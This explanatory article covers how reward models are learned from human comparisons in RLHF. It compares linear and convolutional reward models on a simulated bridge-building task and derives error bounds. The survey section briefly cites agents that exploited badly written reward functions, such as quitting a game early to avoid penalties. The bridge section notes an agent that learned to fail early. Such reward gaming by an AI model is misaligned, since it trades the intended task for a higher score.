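# Linear and neural-network reward models learned from few human comparisons

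## How a reward model is learned from comparisons of episodes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer program to do a task when it is hard to write a formula for how well the task is done. A person looks at pairs of attempts and picks the better one in each pair. These choices are used to train a reward model, a function that gives every situation and action a score, and the program then learns by trial and error to score highly. RLHF is best known today for its use in training chatbots, but much of the basic research on it used simulated robots and video games, where attempts are easy to produce and a researcher can check the result.

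An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each time step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a segment is a short clip of an episode (papers often use "trajectory" for either). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which returns a number for each state and action, and the agent adjusts its policy to maximize the return, which is the total of these numbers over an episode.

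Writing a suitable reward function is often difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a household robot, and cites agents that exploited badly written reward functions, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid negative rewards. A person can't realistically score every step instead, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out. The reward model therefore scores the steps in the person's place.

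### The loop

One pass through RLHF has four steps.

1. Train the policy on the current reward model. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward model supplies the number that a hand-written function would otherwise supply. On the first pass there is no reward model worth training on, so the policy simply acts at random.
2. Generate episodes by running the policy in the environment and recording what happens.
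3. Collect comparisons. The system selects pairs of episodes, or of segments cut from them, and a person says which of the two is better. Many interfaces also accept "tie" and "can't tell".
4. Refit the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far, and go back to the first step.

The steps can overlap. Christiano and colleagues ran them in parallel so that the agent never had to wait for a human answer. Repeating the steps matters more than their order, because as the policy improves, the agent reaches states that no early episode contained, and the reward model's scores there are guesses. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

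The person can be shown whole episodes or short segments. A whole episode reveals the outcome, such as whether a robot reached the door, but one answer then covers every step, and the algorithm has to work out which steps led to it. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) calls this the temporal credit assignment problem. Short segments leave fewer steps to consider but may leave out context. Christiano and colleagues, who used clips of one to two seconds, found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Either way, a choice between two options provides only a single bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes.

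In many experiments, a synthetic teacher answers the comparisons instead of a person. This teacher is a program with a known reward function, and the learner has access only to its answers. The teacher in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) always picks the episode with the higher return and breaks ties at random. Other teachers are programmed to make mistakes, more often when the two episodes have similar returns. Synthetic answers cost nothing, and the researcher can measure the learned reward against the true one. They are also more consistent than human answers. On the simulated-robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

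### Turning choices into scores

The link between a choice and a score is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward model's score of action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(A)$ for the sum of those scores over all the steps of episode $A$. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of a person preferring $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

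Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Chess rating systems use the same principle to predict who wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

Only the gap counts. Adding the same constant to every total leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes, so comparisons never fix a zero point for the scale. (A constant added to every *step* is a different matter. It cancels when both episodes have the same number of steps, and otherwise shifts the balance between the longer and the shorter.)

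Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these probabilities agree with the recorded answers. Let $\mu$ be 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if the person chose $B$, and ½ for a tie. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the dataset $D$:

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)\in D} \Big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\Big].$$

When a person picks one clip over the other, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave it 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.30 at 10%, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

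The formula and the loss are the same whether $r$ is linear or a neural network. Both kinds of model also share the central assumption that people judge a segment by its summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people may instead judge a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, which would cause errors in both kinds of model.

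### The linear reward model

A feature is a number computed from a state and action. In a bridge-building task, for example, one feature might be 1 if the structure has collapsed and 0 if it still stands. Given $d$ features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, a linear reward model is their weighted sum:

$$r_w(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

The designer chooses the features beforehand, and fitting changes only the weights $w$. The model's only input is the $d$ feature values. It is linear because it takes a weighted sum of the features, but the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) includes a collision feature for a simulated car that is an exponential of squared distances to the other vehicle.

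Because the score is a weighted sum at each step, the total over an episode is also a weighted sum. Write $\Phi(A)$ for the features of episode $A$ added up over its steps. Then $R(A) = w\cdot\Phi(A)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))\big).$$

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the difference of summed features as its input and no intercept term. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) set up their learner this way in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Summing the features reduces an episode of any length to $d$ numbers before fitting. The loss is convex in the weights, so a fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the lowest.

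Take a simulated car with two features: the distance covered in a step, in tens of metres, and a second feature that is 1 if the car touches the kerb in that step and 0 otherwise. Car $A$ covers 60 metres and touches the kerb twice, so $\Phi(A) = (6, 2)$. Car $B$ covers 40 metres without touching it, so $\Phi(B) = (4, 0)$. Suppose the current weights are 0.5 for distance and −0.2 for contact. Then

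$$R(A) = 0.5\times 6 - 0.2\times 2 = 2.6, \qquad R(B) = 0.5\times 4 = 2.0,$$

and the model gives $A$ a probability of $\sigma(0.6) = 0.646$. The person picks $B$. The loss on this comparison is $-\log(1 - 0.646) = 1.04$.

To reduce the loss, the fitting procedure moves the weights against its gradient. For logistic regression, the gradient is $(P(A \succ B) - \mu)$ times the feature difference, here $0.646 \times (2, 2) = (1.29, 1.29)$. Subtracting one tenth of this gradient changes the weights to 0.371 and −0.329, which lowers $P(A \succ B)$ to 0.521 and the loss to 0.74.

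Both weights dropped by the same amount because $A$ exceeded $B$ by 2 on both features. The person presumably minded the kerb and not the distance, but one answer is not enough to determine which feature decided the choice. Suppose that in another comparison both cars stay off the kerb, one covers 70 metres and the other 40, and the person picks the one that went further. The feature difference is (3, 0), so the update changes only the distance weight, which rises from 0.371 to 0.445 with the same step size. With only two features, a few varied comparisons are enough to separate their effects.

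### The neural reward model

A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, $r_\theta(s,a) = f_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ is the set of the network's adjustable parameters. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, and the last layer produces the score. The input is usually the raw state, perhaps with the action. For Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues used the last four screen images as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. For simulated robots, they used a much smaller network with two layers of 64 units. With ten inputs, a network of that shape has 4,929 parameters, while a linear model on ten features has ten.

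The network scores each step separately, and the scores are then summed over the episode. A pair of episodes therefore can't be reduced to a single difference of features, as it can with a linear model, and each update that uses a comparison has to run the network on every step of both episodes. The loss is also no longer convex, so two fits to the same comparisons can reach different solutions if they start from different random weights.

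Linear models came first. In a 2017 review of the field, Wirth and colleagues wrote that the most common approach to scoring was still a linear function of a feature vector, usually with predefined features. Deep reward models became common after Christiano and colleagues published their results that same year, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that most recent work uses non-linear models.

### What goes into the network

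"Linear or neural" leaves open what the model takes as input, and papers that compare the two do not always keep the questions apart.

A network given the same hand-made features as the linear model has the same information, and its only advantage is that it can combine the features more freely. In the car example, it could learn that brushing the kerb is harmless at a crawl but terrible at speed. The linear model can't express this with weights on distance and contact unless someone adds their product as a third feature. But the network still couldn't take a pedestrian into account, since neither feature depends on one.

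The inputs to a network on the raw state include information about the pedestrian, the clouds and the colour of the road. In the standard set-up, the network has to learn from comparisons which of these matter. If it does worse than a linear model on well-chosen features, the result combines the effects of the network's more flexible form and the loss of the designer's knowledge about which features matter.

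Lambert describes the usual reward model for chatbots as a language model with a small added linear layer that turns the network's final internal representation of a text into one score. Whether to call this model linear depends on which parts training adjusts. If training adjusts the whole network, the features change with every update and the model is neural. If training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the network frozen, the problem is again logistic regression, on features that the network learned from other data.

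Some reward models combine linear and neural parts. The driving model of Katz and colleagues is a weighted sum of four hand-made features and a fifth that a small network computes. Training adjusts the network and the weights together, so the model as a whole is neural, but a reader can still interpret the weights on the four hand-made features.

### Four things called efficiency

When a paper calls a reward model "efficient", it may mean that the model needs few comparisons from a person, few episodes played by the agent, few gradient steps (single updates of the parameters) to fit, or few hours of human and machine time.

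In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the runs with human feedback used 5,500 comparisons, and the agents trained for 50 million time steps. The reward model typically processed one label for every ten time steps, or about five million in total, so it processed each comparison about 900 times on average. Training took about a day and cost roughly 25 dollars in computing. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage.

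Reducing one requirement can increase another. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips, whereas earlier work showed them whole episodes. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that work but needed less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quick to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to compare imagined episodes, described only by their feature totals, so learning the reward requires comparisons but no episodes from the environment.

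When the number of human answers is fixed, sample efficiency measures only how many comparisons a model needs, so a sample-efficient model may still be slow to fit. Wirth and colleagues expect human answers to be harder to obtain than episodes. This is reasonable in a fast simulator, but on a physical robot an episode may be expensive or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that when each round of policy training is slow, practitioners may have to ask for comparisons in larger batches between refits, which can raise the number of comparisons they need.

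## A bridge-building experiment in which the linear model won

In the 2023–24 academic year, El Amrani, a student at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, trained a linear and a neural-network reward model on the same simulated construction task, with the same number of comparisons. El Amrani reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures* that the agent trained on the linear model built a bridge in every test episode, while the agent trained on the neural model never built one.

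This semester project used one graphics processor and ran most conditions only once, so it is weak evidence for any general rule. But it reports enough detail to check many of its numbers by hand. It also raises a question that anyone with few comparisons will face. When a network fails and a linear model with six weights succeeds, is the network the wrong model, or has it had too little training?

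### The task

The simulated world is a flat grid of small equilateral triangles, subject to gravity. Two robot arms have to bridge the gap between two fixed supports with hexagonal blocks. The blocks aren't glued, so only friction and compression hold the finished bridge together.

A single agent controls both arms. At each step, one arm holds the last block while the other places a new block against it, and then the first arm lets go. The agent chooses only which side of the last block the new one goes against. An episode ends when the structure collapses, when two blocks overlap, or when a bridge connects the supports and stands without the arms.

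El Amrani used a 15 by 15 grid, a limit of 15 blocks, and gaps 1 to 7 triangles wide. The friction coefficient was 0.7, which El Amrani compared to sticking the blocks together with mortar. That is the top of the 0.5 to 0.7 range that Vallat (2023) measured for wooden blocks in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Assembly of a Spanning Structure*, the master's thesis that introduced the task. In Vallat's experiments, a straight row of blocks could cross a gap of up to four triangles, and wider gaps needed an arch. El Amrani rated this setting as medium-low in difficulty, although gaps of 6 and 7 started to be challenging.

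The simulator has some connection to real construction. In *Reinforcement learning for scaffold-free construction of spanning structures*, Vallat, Wang and colleagues (2023) had two physical robot arms assemble two of the bridges their agent had designed, using 3D-printed blocks with sandpaper on the sides, and both bridges stood.

### The reward that Vallat tuned by hand

An agent rewarded only for finishing a bridge gets almost no guidance early in training, because it hardly ever finishes one. Vallat therefore wrote a reward function that also rewards progress. It is a weighted sum of six features that the simulator computes for each block. Vallat and colleagues describe the function in words, and the thesis gives the numbers.

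| Feature | Value for each block placed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Always 1 | −0.2 |
| Closer | 1 if the block narrows the gap | 0.4 |
| Success | 1 if a stable bridge now connects the supports | 5 |
| Failure | 1 if the structure collapses or blocks overlap | −2 |
| Sides | Number of new contacts between faces | 0.05 |
| Opposing sides | Number of opposing faces in contact | 0 |

Suppose the agent bridges a gap with five blocks, each of which narrows the gap. The first four make one contact each and the last makes two. The total reward is

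$$5 + 5\times(0.4 - 0.2) + 6\times 0.05 = 6.3.$$

Most of this comes from the success bonus. The smaller weights matter because they guide the agent before it has succeeded, but they were hard to get right, and Vallat tried several sets. A large bonus for narrowing the gap led to direct structures, and a small one to convoluted ones. A fixed penalty per block sped up learning, but sometimes the agent learned to fail early rather than try anything. The "closer" bonus is the same however far a block advances, so many small advances earn more than a few large ones, which encourages the agent to build arches.

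El Amrani wanted to replace this tuning with comparisons. Someone who can't say whether "closer" should be worth 0.4 or 0.8 may still be able to tell which of two attempted bridges is better.

### Two reward models and 400 comparisons

The linear reward model used Vallat's six features, and only the weights had to be learned. They started at random values.

The neural reward model was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network designed for images and grids. A convolution layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it can detect a pattern in one part of the grid after learning it in another. The input was a picture of the construction in seven channels. Three channels marked the sides of the blocks, and the other four marked the supports, the arm holding each block, the support to which each part of the structure was connected, and the block placed last.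 Four convolution layers with 64 channels processed this picture, followed by three fully connected layers of 64 units and a single output, the reward. The convolution windows were 3 by 3, and a standard layer of that kind between 64 channels has 36,928 parameters, compared with six in the whole linear model.

In most experiments, a synthetic teacher answered the comparisons using Vallat's reward. It compared whole episodes, which last only a few seconds, and made no mistakes. Each run went through the RLHF loop 20 times, with 1,000 episodes of policy training in each round.

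The budget was 400 comparisons, or 20 per round on average. El Amrani allocated them on a "hyperbolic" schedule. In the open-source library imitation, which inspired the project's code, this setting gives fewer comparisons to later rounds, on the assumption that the policy is better and more stable by then. El Amrani fitted the reward model only to a buffer of the latest 100 comparisons.

After the 20 rounds, El Amrani trained an agent on each finished reward model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and trained another directly on Vallat's reward as a benchmark. Each agent trained for 20,000 episodes with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring.

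### Returns and success rates

The table gives average results over 100 test episodes. All returns are measured with Vallat's reward, whichever reward the agent was trained on.

| Reward used to train the agent | Return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vallat's reward (direct reinforcement learning) | 6.03 | 100% |
| Linear model, random queries | 6.17 | 100% |
| Linear model, disagreement queries | 6.05 | 100% |
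| CNN model, random queries | −1.32 | 0% |
| Linear model, human answers, stopped after 11 of 20 rounds | 5.00 | 100% |

These returns appear to be undiscounted totals. El Amrani defines the return with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, but with Vallat's weights a discounted return could not exceed 5.5.

The linear model's lead of 0.14 over direct training means little. Each figure comes from a single training run. Vallat's reward also adds a net 0.25 for every block that narrows the gap and makes one contact, so a longer bridge can score higher without being better.

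The CNN result is much larger than any such effect. An average of −1.32 is about what an agent earns if it places three useful blocks and then causes a collapse or a collision. The agent's success rate was zero, so it failed even on the narrowest gaps, which are much easier than the widest.

The success rates of 0% and 100% should be interpreted carefully because in these tests the agent always took the action that its policy rated most likely to be right. The simulator is deterministic, so the agent builds the same structure every time it begins from the same starting position. A hundred episodes are therefore not a hundred independent tests, and an agent with a slight preference for the right block at every step scores the same 100% as one that is nearly certain.

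The agents differed more during training, when they chose actions at random in proportion to the policy's probabilities. An agent that was less confident in the right actions therefore failed to complete more bridges. Vallat gives the example of an agent that picks the right action 90% of the time, which would complete a 20-step construction only 12% of the time. On gaps of 6 and 7, the agent trained on Vallat's reward reached a success rate of about 90%, while the one trained on the learned linear reward reached only about 60%. The learned reward helped during roughly the first 1,000 rounds of policy training but seemed to hurt later. The linear model was good enough to produce a working policy, but not as good as the reward it was meant to recover.

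### How close the learned weights came

A linear model and a synthetic teacher let us compare the learned weights directly with the true ones. El Amrani prints all the weights after subtracting their mean. For Vallat's reward the mean is 0.54, so the weight of 0.4 for "closer" becomes −0.14.

| Weights | Action | Closer | Success | Failure | Sides | Opposing sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallat's, mean subtracted | −0.74 | −0.14 | 4.46 | −2.54 | −0.49 | −0.54 |
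| Linear, at the start | −2.80 | 3.46 | 0.51 | −1.37 | 1.22 | −1.01 |
| Linear, after 20 rounds | −0.84 | 0.74 | 3.44 | −2.80 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Linear, disagreement queries | −0.40 | 0.51 | 2.28 | −2.22 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Linear, human answers, 11 rounds | 0.41 | 0.76 | 3.07 | −3.78 | −1.25 | 0.78 |

One way to summarize the agreement is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights $w$ and the true weights $w^*$:

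$$\cos(w, w^*) = \frac{w\cdot w^*}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, and it ignores their overall size. From the printed values, the cosine at the start is

$$\frac{7.29}{4.95\times 5.24} = 0.28,$$

which is unremarkable. About three in ten random starting points would have agreed with Vallat's weights at least this well. After 20 rounds it is

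$$\frac{23.26}{4.59\times 5.24} = 0.97.$$

So 400 comparisons were enough to turn an arbitrary set of six weights into one that points almost the same way as the teacher's.

But "success" and "failure" have the largest weights and account for 97% of the product $w\cdot w^*$ in the second calculation. For the other four weights alone, the cosine is only 0.64. The model had learned to reward finished bridges and penalize collapses, but its weights for the steps along the way were much less accurate. This fits the training curves, since the smaller weights matter most on wide gaps, where the agent has to place many blocks before the bridge succeeds or fails.

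The learned weight for "closer" was further from its true value than any other except "success". It fell from 3.46 to 0.74 during learning, but the printed true value is negative. Subtracting the mean partly explains the difference in sign, since Vallat's original weight was also positive. But the learned reward still overvalued this feature. It gave a block that narrowed the gap 22% of the success bonus, compared with 8% in Vallat's original reward.

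El Amrani suspects that this excess reward hurt the agent on wide gaps, and shows a bridge with a useless extra block on top, which the agent probably placed because it came nearer to the other side. The printed weights only partly support this. Under the learned reward, such a block gets 0.74 for "closer" but loses 0.84 for "action" and at least 0.18 for "sides", so it lowers the total by at least 0.28. The agent would prefer it only to a block that does not narrow the gap at all.

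El Amrani also notes that some weights were still clearly rising or falling when the run ended. The "success" weight hardly changed until round 10, when it began to increase. Finished bridges were rare in the first rounds, and a comparison in which neither episode succeeds gives no information about that weight. Even a model with six weights therefore depended on the policy to produce informative episodes, and the number of comparisons alone does not measure how much information the model had to learn from.

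### Choosing the comparisons by disagreement

Choosing pairs at random seems wasteful when the number of comparisons is limited. El Amrani tested a common alternative, which Christiano and colleagues had also used. He trained three linear reward models side by side, each from its own random start. In each round, the program drew twice as many candidate pairs as it needed, used all three models to predict the teacher's answers, and kept the half on which the predictions varied most.

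Choosing queries by disagreement brought no measurable benefit. The final agent again succeeded every time, the success rates during training were nearly the same as with random pairs, and the run took a day longer. The weights were slightly worse, with a cosine of 0.94. In Vallat's reward with the mean subtracted, the bonus for success is 1.76 times the penalty for failure. The model with random queries learned a ratio of 1.23, and the model with disagreement queries learned a ratio of 1.03.

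One run of each method is not enough to conclude that disagreement queries are harmful here, but the result agrees with Christiano and colleagues' earlier finding that they made performance worse on some tasks. El Amrani suggests trying ten models instead of three. The test covered only linear models, and because it showed so little benefit, El Amrani used random queries for the CNN. The project therefore did not test whether better-chosen comparisons would have helped the network.

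### A person in place of the program

In the last experiment, a person answered the comparisons for a linear model. The interface showed two constructions, one above the other, with four possible answers: top, same, bottom and not sure. Technical problems stopped the run after 11 of the 20 rounds. An agent then trained on the unfinished reward for the full 20,000 episodes and succeeded in every test.

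These weights resemble Vallat's, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, though there is no true reward to compare them with. The person penalized failure even more heavily than Vallat did. The main differences are in the weights for "action" and "opposing sides", which are positive here, so the agent received a small reward for every extra block.

El Amrani traces this to the early rounds, when most attempts failed at the first or second block. The person tended to prefer whichever attempt had got further, even if several of its blocks were in nonsensical places. That was sensible when both attempts were bad, but the model could represent it only as a bonus for more blocks. Both weights were falling when the run stopped, which suggests that later comparisons between better bridges were correcting them.

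The effect shows in the agent's return of 5.00. A successful episode earns 5 for the finished bridge, so the agent's other rewards and penalties summed to zero on average, compared with about 1 for the agent trained on Vallat's reward. The human-trained agent was placing more blocks that incurred a penalty and did not bring the two sides closer. During training, it did worse than the agents whose reward came from the synthetic teacher on narrow gaps, where complex structures are a hindrance, and slightly better on wide gaps.

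This is the most relevant result for someone who can collect only a few comparisons from a real person. The person did not answer by computing a weighted sum of six features, yet a linear model trained on about half of the planned rounds was good enough for the agent to build every bridge. But only one run used a person's answers, and no CNN was trained on human answers.

### Why did the network fail?

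El Amrani's explanation for the result is that the CNN "quite likely" needed many more episodes to converge, particularly on tasks of medium-low difficulty. El Amrani did not test this explanation, because a single CNN run took more than five days, and warns that both the results and the explanations should be treated with caution because most experiments were run only once.

"More episodes" could mean that the agent makes more attempts at building, that the network takes more gradient steps on the answers it already has, or that the teacher answers more comparisons. Only the last would add information about what the teacher wants, and it isn't available when the teacher is a person with a fixed budget of comparisons.

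A lack of training is a more plausible explanation than an unsuitable architecture, because the agent's own networks, which choose its actions and predict its returns, succeeded with the same kind of convolutional encoder as the reward model. They learned to cross every gap within 20,000 episodes when trained on Vallat's reward, so the encoder can extract what the task requires from the grid. But the agent's networks received a numerical reward for every block, whereas the reward model received one answer for each pair of episodes, 400 in all. This comparison can't show whether the reward model had too few answers or too few gradient steps.

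Several other features of the design could also have contributed to the gap between the two models:

- Most conditions had a single run. The final CNN depends on its random starting weights and on the episodes that the agent happens to produce, so a second run might have gone differently.
- The teacher's reward was exactly a weighted sum of the linear model's six features, so some setting of the six weights reproduces it perfectly. A person's preferences come with no such guarantee.
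- "Success" and "failure" were inputs to the linear model. To compute them, the simulator checks for overlaps and solves a system of constraints on the forces between the blocks. The CNN had only the picture of the grid.
- The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, was 0.0001 for the linear model and 0.00003 for the CNN, and both had the same number of training passes per round.
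- Each refit used at most the latest 100 comparisons. That is plenty of answers per weight for a model with six weights, and very few for a network with more than 100,000.
- El Amrani rescaled the linear weights to match the size of Vallat's, so that the agent's existing settings would still suit the reward, and describes no such step for the CNN.
- The project reports how the CNN-trained agent performed, but not how often the CNN itself predicted the teacher's answers correctly. Without that figure, a bad reward model looks the same as a reasonable one that the agent failed to exploit.

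A small network trained on the six features would have separated the effect of the model's form from the effect of its inputs. If it had matched the linear model, the CNN's poor performance would be mostly due to the difficulty of extracting useful information from the grid. If it had also performed poorly, the more likely cause would be the network's extra flexibility or the way it was fitted.

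## How many comparisons each model needs

El Amrani gave both reward models the same 400 comparisons. That is plenty for the linear model's six weights, and a short calculation shows how precisely they can be estimated. The network has more than 100,000 parameters and each comparison carries one bit, but this only partly supports the conclusion that 400 comparisons are too few for the network.

### The error of a linear model

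For comparison $i$, write $x_i = \Phi(A_i) - \Phi(B_i)$ for the difference in summed features and $p_i = \sigma(w\cdot x_i)$ for the probability that the model gives to episode $A_i$. Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - \mu_i)\,x_i = 0.$$

Suppose the person's answers really follow the Bradley-Terry model with true weights $w^*$. The gradient at $w^*$ will still not be exactly zero, because the answers are partly random. Each answer has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the gradient at $w^*$ has covariance

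$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

The same matrix $H$ is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The fitted weights differ from $w^*$ by about $-H^{-1}g$, the shift needed to cancel a stray gradient $g$. The covariance of that error is $H^{-1}HH^{-1} = H^{-1}$.

To get numbers out of this, assume that the feature differences are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the true weight vector has length 1. Then $H$ is close to $nv$ times the identity matrix, where $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. This average can't exceed 0.25, and under these assumptions it is 0.207. (Along the direction of $w^*$ itself the figure is 0.144, but errors in that direction only stretch or shrink the weights.) Each weight therefore has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nv}$, and the length of the whole error vector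 is about

$$\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{nv}}.$$

The error grows as the square root of $d/n$, so doubling the number of features $d$ requires doubling the number of comparisons $n$ to keep the same total error. Halving the error requires four times as many comparisons.

The agent's behaviour depends mainly on the direction of the weights, which we can measure by the cosine between the fitted vector and $w^*$. Errors in the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $w^*$ tilt the fitted vector away from it. If each weight has standard error $s$, the expected cosine is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+(d-1)s^2}$.

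| | 100 comparisons | 400 comparisons | 1,600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error per weight | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| Cosine with 2 features | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cosine with 6 features | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cosine with 20 features | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Cosine with 60 features | no reliable fit | 0.76 | 0.92 |

These are large-sample approximations and somewhat optimistic where the features are a sizeable fraction of the comparisons.

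The empty cell marks a different kind of failure, in which the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. When there are at least as many features as comparisons, some set of weights can generally match every answer, including the mistaken ones. Doubling those weights makes the model more confident in every answer and lowers the loss further, and many different weight directions do this equally well. This can also happen when there are more comparisons than features. If the answers were coin flips, the chance that some set of weights matched all of them would be exactly one half at two comparisons per feature, and informative answers raise that chance. With 60 features and 100 comparisons, a perfect fit is therefore likely and is very little evidence that the model is accurate.

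In the bridge experiment, the linear model reached a cosine of 0.97 after 400 comparisons, matching the table's figure for six features. The match is partly a coincidence, because the synthetic teacher made no mistakes and each refit used only the latest 100 answers. Answers from an error-free teacher also don't determine the size of the weights, since the true weights predict every answer correctly and larger multiples of them give those answers higher probability.

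The bridge features were probably also correlated. Every block adds to "action", and most useful blocks also add to "closer" and "sides", so these totals tend to rise together. A correlation of 0.95 between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about ten, so reaching the same precision takes about ten times as many comparisons. This may partly explain why the small weights came out so much worse than "success" and "failure".

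### What the comparisons have to cover

The derivation above relied on a large sample and convenient features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound that needs neither. For any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

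- $\hat w$ is the fitted weight vector and $w^*$ the true one, with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons.
- $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. At 5%, $\log(1/\delta)$ is 3.
- $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ records how much the compared options differed in each direction, and $I$ is the identity matrix.
- $\lVert u \rVert_M$ stands for $\sqrt{u^\top M u}$, a length that counts errors more heavily in directions where $M$ is large.
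- $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $\Sigma + \lambda I$ invertible.
- $B$ is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector, and $L$ is the greatest length of a feature vector.
- $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB})$ is the slope of the logistic function at $LB$.
- $C$ is a constant that is the same for every problem.

The rate is again the square root of $d/n$. Zhu and colleagues prove this version for comparisons of single actions. They extend the rate to comparisons of whole episodes, with the feature differences summed over the steps.

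The slope $\gamma$ can matter more than the number of features. When $LB$ rises from 1 to 5, $1/\gamma^2$ rises from about 26 to about 22,600, so the bound requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons. This is because a person almost always picks the better of two very different options, and an answer that was nearly certain in advance reveals little about the weights.

If no comparison pairs a finished bridge with an unfinished one, $\Sigma$ is zero in the direction of the "success" weight. Error in that weight then adds nothing to the left-hand side, so the bound allows the weight to be wrong by any amount that $B$ permits. The first ten rounds of the bridge run came close to this because they had few finished bridges.

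An accurate estimate on the options a person has compared is therefore not enough to train a good policy. For a one-step problem, Zhu and colleagues bound the loss in true reward by the right-hand side above multiplied by

$$\Big\lVert (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))] - u\big)\Big\rVert.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the expectation is its average feature vector, and $u$ is any fixed reference vector. This factor, the coverage condition, stays small if the comparisons varied in the directions that distinguish the best policy from the reference, and becomes very large if they did not. The reference vector is included because only differences in reward between actions matter. If one action has features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0), comparing them reveals nothing about the first weight, but that weight adds the same amount to both rewards, and setting $u$ to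 (1, 0) removes it from the calculation.

The guarantee applies to a cautious policy, which maximises the reward under the least favourable weights compatible with the answers. A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which it loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however many comparisons there are. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe a set of comparisons that would cause this kind of failure. A person compares the first action with the second many times, and the second with the third equally often, but compares the third with the fourth only once. The model learns about the fourth action from that one answer alone, and if the answer happens to favour that action, the policy may choose it permanently.

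Repeating the RLHF loop gives some protection against errors in the reward model, because an action that the model scores too highly will appear in the next batch of episodes, where a person can rank it lower.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for more than six features and a large enough sample, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ on every problem with a given level of coverage. The linear model's rate is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case, though a method may do much better on a particular task.

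### 150 comparisons on a simple task

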